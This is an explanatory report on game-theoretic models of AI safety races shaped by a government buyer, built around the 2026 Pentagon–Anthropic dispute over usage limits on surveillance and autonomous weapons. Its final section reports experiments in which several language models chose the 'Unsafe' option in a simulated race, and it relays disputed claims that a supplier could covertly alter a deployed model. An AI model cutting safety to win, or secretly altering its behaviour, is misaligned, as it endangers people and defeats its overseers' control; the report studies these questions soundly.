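# AI safety races shaped by a government buyer: how to model them and test what changes the outcome

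## What it means for a buyer to shape a safety race

An AI safety race is a competition in which AI companies weaken their safeguards because each fears losing ground to rivals that weaken theirs. Formal models of such races usually assume that whoever first reaches a more capable system wins the market, and they treat that rule as given rather than as anyone's choice. But sometimes much of the reward comes from one customer, such as a government that buys AI for its armed forces. That government decides which companies get contracts, on what terms, and what happens to a company that refuses them. In early 2026 the US Department of War (in statute still the Department of Defense) moved to exclude Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, as the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract*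 (2026).

The buyer is the government body that purchases AI and decides what to reward or penalize. A safeguard is any limit that a company places on its own AI. A buyer can push companies to strengthen their safeguards as well as to weaken them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, treats purchasing rules as a middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing, and recommends that governments require their AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance against AI risks. Either way, the buyer partly sets the terms of the race, and working out the consequences takes a little game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

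### Reading a payoff table

Two cafés face each other across a square, and each owner must decide whether to close on Sundays. Both owners would like the day off, and if both close, most of their regulars will come back on Monday. But a café that opens alone picks up the other's customers, some of them permanently. A payoff table lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is café A's payoff.

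| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B closes, A gets 3 from closing and 4 from opening, so opening is A's best reply, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does. If B opens, A gets 1 from closing and 2 from opening, so opening is again the best reply. A choice that is the best reply to everything the other side might do is a dominant choice. B faces the same numbers, so both cafés open and each gets 2. That pair of choices is an equilibrium, because neither café gains by changing its own choice alone. Each would get 3 if both closed, so an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another pair of choices would.

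This pattern is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for it only requires each player to know its own payoffs. The café owners need not distrust or misread each other, and a friendly talk between them won't change the outcome unless it changes a payoff.

Changing the story a little gives two other patterns, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* sets beside the first:

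- In the stag hunt there are two stable outcomes. Say Sunday trade is so thin that opening alone is worth less than a shared day off, though closing while the other opens is still worst. Then both closing is an equilibrium and so is both opening, and what each owner expects of the other decides between them.
- In chicken, one side yields and the other does not. Say the square has enough Sunday trade for only one café, and both lose heavily if both open. Each owner's best reply is to do the opposite of the other, so the one who convincingly commits to opening wins.

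The remedy depends on which pattern a real situation fits. In a stag hunt, a believable promise to cooperate is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by breaking its promise even when its partner keeps theirs, so somebody has to change the payoffs. The primer's example is national defense, which the state uses its authority to fund through taxes because nobody would fund it voluntarily. When the buyer is a government, that outside authority is already involved, and it may be changing the payoffs in ways that discourage cooperation.

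The original prisoner's dilemma story is a closer parallel to a buyer shaping a safety race. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can prove only a minor firearms charge. The prosecutor creates the suspects' dilemma by offering this deal, and gets two convictions when both confess.

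Payoffs in these tables can include anything the player cares about. For an AI company, that might mean revenue, reputation, staff resignations, or what its founders believe is right. An analyst can find a dominant choice by ranking the outcomes from 1 to 4, but to work out how much a buyer must pay to change a company's choice, the analyst also needs to know how much more the company values one outcome than another.

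### A buyer and its suppliers

Economists call a party that engages another to act for it a principal, and the party it engages an agent. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), which describes the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains that this relationship is difficult because the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. Strong rewards then pull the agent's effort toward whatever the principal can measure. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend too little time on skills that the tests miss. Similarly, a government that pays for capable models delivered quickly, and cannot easily see how carefully the supplier tested them, should expect the supplier to put too little effort into testing.

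Hart's side of the theory concerns what contracts leave out. The parties cannot foresee every situation, so a contract that doesn't say what happens must at least say who decides when they disagree. Much of the argument over military AI is about that right to decide. When a supplier limits how its product may be used, the usual roles are also reversed, because the buyer's conduct is hidden and the supplier is trying to observe it.

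A buyer's leverage depends on the alternatives each side has. In a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, sellers must accept that buyer's terms because they have no one else to sell to. AI companies are not in that position overall, since they also sell to businesses and the public. For work on US classified networks, though, the government is the only customer, and it has had several suppliers to play off against one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes the government's recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

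A buyer can also depend on its supplier. According to Washington Post reporting that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. This dependence gives the supplier some leverage for as long as replacement is slow, but it also gives the buyer a reason to use stronger measures than switching suppliers.

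### How the US government buys AI

Federal agencies make many of their purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that supplies standard clauses and a standard process for disputes. Many technology companies find it off-putting. In *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists their complaints about intellectual property, the time an award takes, and the need for an accounting system that only the government requires.

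The alternative in the report's title, the "other transaction" agreement, is exempt from the rulebook, so the parties start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms. Pentagon commitments under prototype and production agreements of this kind grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made these agreements the default for projects on the department's software acquisition pathway. A prototype agreement usually needs a "nontraditional" defense contractor to take part, or must meet one of three other conditions. The nontraditional category is broad and, according to GAO, includes Microsoft.

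A small prototype agreement can also lead to a large sale. If the government awarded the prototype competitively and it succeeds, the same company can receive the production work without a new competition. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, guidance from the Pentagon's training university for buyers, adds that the statute requiring competition for ordinary contracts does not apply to other transactions, though officials should seek competition as far as practicable. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a two-year prototype agreement of this type. The government could spend up to $200 million under it but had not promised to pay that amount.

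When an agreement is negotiated from scratch, a company that wants to protect its safeguards can write a limit into it. But the buyer can bargain that limit out, and there are fewer standard terms to fill any gap in the text.

Under ordinary contracts, the government can also leave early without alleging any fault, which is called termination for convenience. The standard clause for fixed-price work, *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), requires only that the contracting officer determine that ending the contract is in the government's interest. Courts and appeal boards have read that phrase broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience*, the grounds they have accepted include a contractor's refusal to accept a modification and a deteriorated business relationship. The contractor receives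 a settlement for its costs and for work already done, but generally not the profit it expected from the remaining work. So if a buyer asks for the removal of a safeguard halfway through such a contract and the contractor refuses, the buyer can usually end the contract at fairly low cost.

Termination rights depend on how the government buys the AI. The rewritten termination rules in *FAR Overhaul* send most commercial products and services to a separate part of the regulation, and under an other transaction agreement the parties have whatever termination rights they negotiated. Some AI reaches the military inside another firm's product, as Claude did through the software company Palantir. A developer in that position may have little direct claim on the government, because under the FAR subcontractors have no direct contract rights against the government when it ends the main contract.

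A model of the buyer also has to treat walking away and imposing a penalty as separate actions. A supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, shuts the company out of those systems, not just out of one contract.

### Three kinds of safeguard

People use "safeguard" for measures that work in quite different ways.

- A contract limit on use is a promise by the buyer not to do certain things with the system, such as mass domestic surveillance. It needs no engineering, but it also stops nothing by itself. Someone has to notice a breach and have a remedy that arrives in time.
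- A refusal built into the model acts at the moment of use. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, or runs a filter alongside it. This needs no court, though it can also block a lawful request that the developer never meant to stop.
- Testing before release happens before any customer is involved. The developer looks for dangerous abilities or behavior and repairs the model or holds it back. The cost is mostly time and staff, and many of the people it protects will never buy anything from the company.

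The US government has not treated these alike. The Department of War's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 went after the first two. It ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, as Defense One (2026) reported, and it told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Tillipman reads that second phrase as reaching technical refusals as well as contract terms, which seems right. Yet in September 2026 the same administration announced a voluntary accord in which leading AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to develop internal controls, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A government can favor checks on whether a system works as designed while rejecting a supplier's say over what the system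 is for. (The January memo also put speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment, so testing was hardly beyond the reach of its pressure.)

This makes it hard to borrow results from existing research, because most race models concern speed and testing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Three racing companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has two firms choose a speed at every date, from a full pause to the maximum. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players choose between Safe and Unsafe. Unsafe is dominant in any single round because it brings more progress and a higher payoff, but over the whole race it raises the risk that the winner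 suffers a setback.

The 2026 dispute concerned limits on use. Skipping tests may let a company release its next model sooner, but deleting a clause about surveillance gets it a sale without speeding up a release. The danger then comes from what the customer does with a working system rather than from a system that fails.

Similar results can have different causes. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each of them race harder because they compete to arrive first. Adding companies may also weaken a supplier that holds out against a buyer, because the buyer can replace it more easily. A common speed limit would not make the supplier harder to replace. The two effects may still be connected, since contract revenue can pay for faster development, and a company that gives way on one safeguard may find the next harder to defend. Those links need separate evidence.

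### The question and the order of work

A buyer's objection to a safeguard may be justified, so a fair model has to allow for cases in which dropping the safeguard is the better outcome. A military that builds a supplier's model into its operations has good reason to fear that the supplier will switch it off during one. Officials can also argue that lawmakers should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than companies through their terms of service. Suppliers can answer that the law does not yet address what these systems make possible, and that they know best where their products are unreliable.

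The remaining practical question is which actions by companies, courts or legislatures can change the outcome when the buyer sets the payoffs. A pledge that leaves all the payoffs the same probably will not change it.

An analyst can start by establishing what the buyer demanded and how each company answered. The next step is to model the race without the buyer, to learn what the companies would have done anyway, and then add the buyer's rewards and penalties. The analyst can then work out the cheapest offers that would get the buyer what it wants, and how its award procedure changes them. After that come two checks: what a contract can enforce, and whether defense purchasing records suggest the sums are large enough to matter. The last step is to test countermeasures, first those one company can take alone, then those companies can take together, and finally rules that bind the buyer.

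## Establish the facts: the Pentagon's 2026 demand and the companies' answers

To model a dispute as a game, an analyst needs to know who made choices, what options each had, who moved when, what each knew at the time, and how each ranked the possible outcomes. Dated documents usually establish who acted and when. Options that nobody took are harder to find, and the best evidence for them is in threats and rejected drafts. The analyst has to infer rankings from what people chose when they had alternatives.

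The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is better documented than most because it went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts, and most of the chronology here follows it. The court ruled mainly for Anthropic, and its views on motive are more open to argument than the dates it gives.

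### From a prototype agreement to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed the prototype agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling. Since both limits were already in place, it was the Pentagon that changed its position.

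In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

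Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of January 9 turned this demand into general policy and gave officials 180 days, or until July 8, to add the "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. An analyst who started with the memo might think that a new rule had caught Anthropic out, when the Pentagon had been asking it for the same thing since the fall. (Press reports can mislead on smaller points too. Defense One wrote that the job of adding the language went to Michael's office, but the Department of War memo gives it to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.)

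DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'* reported that relations got worse in February, after Anthropic asked how US forces had used its technology in capturing Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in conversation with a software vendor, which seems to be the same episode. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of its technology.

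Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any federal agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry toward national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

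### The refusal, the penalty and the rival's agreement

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused the Pentagon's demand on February 26 and offered to help the military move to another provider. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The justifications do conflict, but both threats can still put pressure on the company because each makes the consequences of refusing worse.

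The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell posted that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. In the posts, quoted in Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, he also repeated the demand and the threat of designation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. In the same post, he barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

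Late that night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the agreement came with stated limits on the same two subjects. By March 2, OpenAI had amended it to add language against domestic surveillance, and that language covers commercially purchased personal data.

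The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael completed a four-page memo giving the reasons on March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. He relied on two statutes, so two courts later heard the dispute. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that one of the two written determinations did not arrive until March 19, ten days after the company had sued.

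The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on March 5 that it applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. For the five days between the post and the designation, anyone deciding whether to keep buying from Anthropic had only the post to rely on. A model that includes only the legal penalty will therefore miss some of the threat's effect.

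### Why the Pentagon wanted the limits gone

Michael's main objection was that companies were making decisions that belong to elected officials. Congress passes laws on surveillance, agencies write the regulations, and the military complies, Michael told DefenseScoop in February, so it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top. Michael also gave examples of limits getting in the way, such as a drone swarm near a base or a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. A human may be too slow for either, so a contract that forbids a weapon to act without one could keep the military from responding in time.

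People outside the Pentagon have made versions of this argument. The Tech Policy Press article *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls supplier limits on government "reverse regulation." It accepts that these limits are legal and common, but raises concerns about private firms using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

Michael also wrote in his memo that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain." In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 4 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The two sides could easily describe the same offer differently, because it made Anthropic's rule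 more flexible but would still require an officer with only 90 seconds to phone a supplier for permission.

The Pentagon also doubted that the software would keep working. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, that the model might degrade as the company added data, and that it could contain back doors. Government lawyers repeated the first concern, about wartime, in a March 17 filing, according to *U.S. says Anthropic is an 'unacceptable' national security risk* (Frenkel, 2026).

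The government did not defend the technical part of this argument well. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court it had no "kill switch" and could not see its models once they were deployed. In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model stays fixed and that Anthropic cannot access or alter it. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new version before use. By August, the government had backed away from the claim about back doors.

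But a supplier can cause trouble without a kill switch. It can decline to renew, withhold its next model, or train that model to refuse more requests, and the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. This worry grows with dependence on the vendor. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that the official was shocked to realize how much the military relied on it. Such dependence is a good reason to find a second supplier quickly, but a weaker reason to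 stop defense contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

Hegseth's January memo describes military AI as a race and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. It calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion." It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute.

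If adversaries are about to field similar systems, delay could lead to soldiers' deaths, which a supplier weighing its own risks may not consider. But the memo does not estimate this harm or compare it with the harm from an unreliable system. The argument also applies better to testing than to Anthropic's two limits. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, those limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

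### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic defended the surveillance limit by pointing to a gap in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Those records were of limited use while scattered, but Amodei argued that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A promise to follow the law would therefore not prevent this practice.

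The central disagreement is over uses of AI that Congress has not prohibited. Michael treats them as choices that democratic government has left open to the military. Amodei thinks Congress has not caught up with what AI makes possible. A new statute would meet Michael's objection and might make Anthropic's limit unnecessary, but there wasn't one during the dispute.

Anthropic justified its weapons limit mostly on reliability. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's models are not dependable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted. The reliability argument could weaken as models improve. However, the company also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created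 it, and better test results would not resolve that objection.

Both limits have unclear boundaries. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit as a response to government retaliation but thought the company's red lines "need some refinement." Vagueness is a problem for a buyer, which wants to know before an operation whether a use is allowed. For example, an interceptor that fires at an incoming missile without human approval may count as a fully autonomous weapon, and it resembles the case Michael raised.

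Anthropic accepted in its appeal brief that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, and disputed the penalty it imposed in addition.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI gives different reasons for its choice. It says that the military needs strong models and that OpenAI wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. It also claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions.

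OpenAI is hard to place in a table with two choices, Keep and Drop. It accepted the term the Pentagon demanded, "all lawful purposes," but says it kept its safeguards through other clauses and technical controls it runs itself. Whether that counts as Keep depends on how far those clauses bind the buyer.

OpenAI's February 28 account also seems inconsistent with Hegseth's remark four days earlier that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI may not have raised its red lines by then, or Hegseth may have made the remark as a bargaining tactic. Anthropic had little way of checking. A buyer that negotiates with each supplier separately can tell each one that the others are more willing.

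### Reactions that changed the payoffs

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of its lawsuits on March 9, according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. They called the technical concerns behind Anthropic's limits legitimate. They were acting in a personal capacity and were a small part of either workforce. But AI companies compete hard for researchers, so staff objections to a military contract give a company a reason not to sign it.

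Some users objected too. The Cornell Brooks Tech Policy Institute's *Anthropic vs. the Department of War* (2026), a timeline of the dispute, records a 295 percent surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT. That increase may have started from a small base, and some of those users may have come back, so it is weak evidence of lost revenue. OpenAI amended its agreement within days of announcing it, saying it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible." It is impossible to tell from the dates alone whether public anger sped up the amendment.

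Business customers put pressure on Anthropic in the other direction. Over a hundred sent it inquiries expressing fear and confusion about the government's actions. Counting every inquiry as a lost customer would exaggerate the penalty, but Anthropic did lose business. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to the military dispute. Defense contractors also began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop.

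Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." It made that estimate while seeking relief in court, and a judge blocked the measures on March 26, before they had been in effect for long. But even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of the agreement Anthropic had put at risk by refusing.

Neither company could have known all this when it chose. A model of their late-February decisions should therefore use the reactions each company expected at the time. The actual reactions belong in a model of the next supplier's choice, because that supplier has seen them.

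### After the determination

Civilian agencies followed Trump's order quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury and State Departments dropped them too. None of these agencies had been negotiating over weapons or surveillance. In August 2025 the General Services Administration had agreed to make Claude available across all three branches of government.

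Parts of the government were soon working with Anthropic again. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. Later that month Amodei held talks at the White House. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA were starting to use the model.

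The California court struck down one designation in August, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

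### Two ways to misread the record

Public statements may not reveal each side's actual payoffs. The Pentagon went to great lengths to remove the limits, even though Parnell had posted that it had no interest in either use. Taken literally, his post means that the Pentagon gained nothing from removing them. It may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other suppliers, or to keep open uses that fall near the edge of the limits. Amodei kept exchanging contract drafts with Michael until March 4, although "cannot in good conscience" sounds as if no offer could have moved Anthropic.

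Public statements are better modeled as moves, because they make it more embarrassing to back down. This applies both to a company that announces a firm limit and to a secretary who announces that the Pentagon "will never waver." Choices are better evidence of payoffs than statements are. By refusing, Anthropic revealed that it valued the two limits more than keeping the contract and avoiding whatever penalty it expected. This gives only a loose lower bound on their value to Anthropic, since the company may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat or that the courts would allow it.

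The courts differed on what the buyer was punishing. The Washington appeals court's order of April 8, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the determination. The District Court concluded that the trigger was Anthropic's public criticism. If the appeals court is right, any company that refuses should expect a similar penalty, but if the District Court is right, a company that refuses quietly might lose only the contract. Michael's memo cites both the contract terms and the hostile publicity, so it doesn't settle which court is right.

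Officials on the buyer's side sent conflicting signals, so treating the buyer as a single actor is another mistake. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic." A day later, Michael announced that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

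These contradictions could also come from a unified buyer that punishes a supplier in public, as a warning to the others, and then signs with it in private. The District Court thought the record plausibly fitted something like this. Treating the Pentagon as one player is a reasonable start, but a supplier that negotiates with one official can't be sure that an agreement will bind other officials, which lowers the value of any concession it makes.

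For this reason, the table lists the President and the civilian agencies separately from the Pentagon. It includes Google and xAI because they held awards with the same maximum value and were alternative suppliers for the Pentagon.

| Player | Main options | What it knew when it moved | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leaders | Accept the two limits; change supplier; designate Anthropic; invoke the Defense Production Act | How much the military relied on Claude; Anthropic's refusal; presumably, how near OpenAI was to signing | The classified annex to the January memo; which milder measures, if any, they considered |
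| President and civilian agencies | Leave the matter to the Pentagon; stop using Anthropic everywhere | That Anthropic had publicly refused | Who proposed extending the penalty to every agency |
| Anthropic | Accept all lawful uses; offer narrower limits; refuse quietly; refuse in public | Both threats, but not the Pentagon's written reasons and probably not the state of OpenAI's talks | The weakest limits it would have accepted |
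| OpenAI | Sign; wait; refuse alongside Anthropic | The threats and, by the time of its announcement, the penalty; by its own account, not why Anthropic's talks had failed | The full contract; when it settled the main terms |
| Google and xAI | Accept all lawful uses; ask for limits; stay out of classified work | The January memo and, from February 27, what had happened to Anthropic | Whether they asked for limits in private |

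## Model the race before the buyer enters

To tell how much of the companies' behavior in 2026 was due to the Pentagon, an analyst needs to estimate how they would have competed without it. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of AI races with no dominant customer. Their predictions about when companies cut safety differ, mostly because they use different assumptions about the prize, the danger, and whether companies can respond to one another.

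### A single choice of safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

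A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses the highest safety level, s, at which it can still win. Its lead in capability over the runner-up is d. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its own safety level to just below s − d, which gives it a probability of about s − d of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s × enmity is greater than d, so the leader can't be safer than d ÷ enmity without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level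 is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

This race is more dangerous when the teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 0 and 42 percent. These figures assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually raises the risk.

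Each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival that cuts corners. The only drawback of safety is a lower chance of winning.

### Safe or Unsafe, round after round

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two companies each choose to play Safe or Unsafe in every round of a race. A Safe company pays a cost c. An Unsafe company avoids this cost and moves s times as fast. The companies share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes the race first gets a much larger prize, B. An Unsafe company risks a setback that wipes out its payoffs. There may also be some chance each round that others discover it is playing Unsafe, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

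With a benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, an Unsafe speed of 1.5 and no chance of detection, a round pays as follows:

| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

If both companies play Safe, each gets half of the 4 minus a safety cost of 1, which leaves 1. If only A plays Unsafe, it accounts for 60 percent of their combined speed, so it gets 2.4 and B gets 1.6 minus the safety cost, or 0.6. Unsafe is the dominant choice in this table, but a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma because each company gets more when both play Unsafe (2) than when both play Safe (1). It becomes one only when the risk of a setback is high enough.

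In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two Unsafe companies finish s times sooner than two Safe ones, so they earn the prize at s times the rate, but each may lose everything to a setback. Han and colleagues calculate that the companies are better off if both play Safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when s is 1.5.

They may still play Unsafe. In this model, companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, and Safe has the advantage only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. Two companies playing the same strategy each get half, while an Unsafe company takes the whole prize from a Safe rival. Between 33 and 78 percent, companies play Unsafe even though all of them would do better if they all played Safe. Below 33 percent, they all do better if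 they all play Unsafe. These comparisons count only the racers' payoffs, so speed could still be bad for everyone else.

In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. Unsafe play then becomes rare if either the risk of a setback or the chance of detection is high enough. Companies can even be so careful that they reduce their own payoffs.

### How people and language models play it

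For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a version of this game, and 340 completed the experiment. Players raced in pairs. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The table shows the payoffs for each round, and whoever had moved further at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

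Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Players in this game are strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 60 percent, each expects about 27. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with less than a 7 percent risk of a setback.

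Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their choices in a separate gambling task would help predict how they raced. The results supported neither prediction. (The researchers added the 10 percent version later.)

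Their explanation of the results comes from exploratory analysis. In their main regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival chose it. But in the type of regression they planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive overall, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title, because it depends on which other variables the regression includes. Since every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, the experiment can't show what a bigger prize would do, or even that competition caused the Unsafe choices.

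In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the race with seven language models and compared 60 players' records from each with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not consistently rise or fall as the number of players increased.

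The researchers also checked whether a language model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Analysts should therefore be wary of using language models to simulate AI companies.

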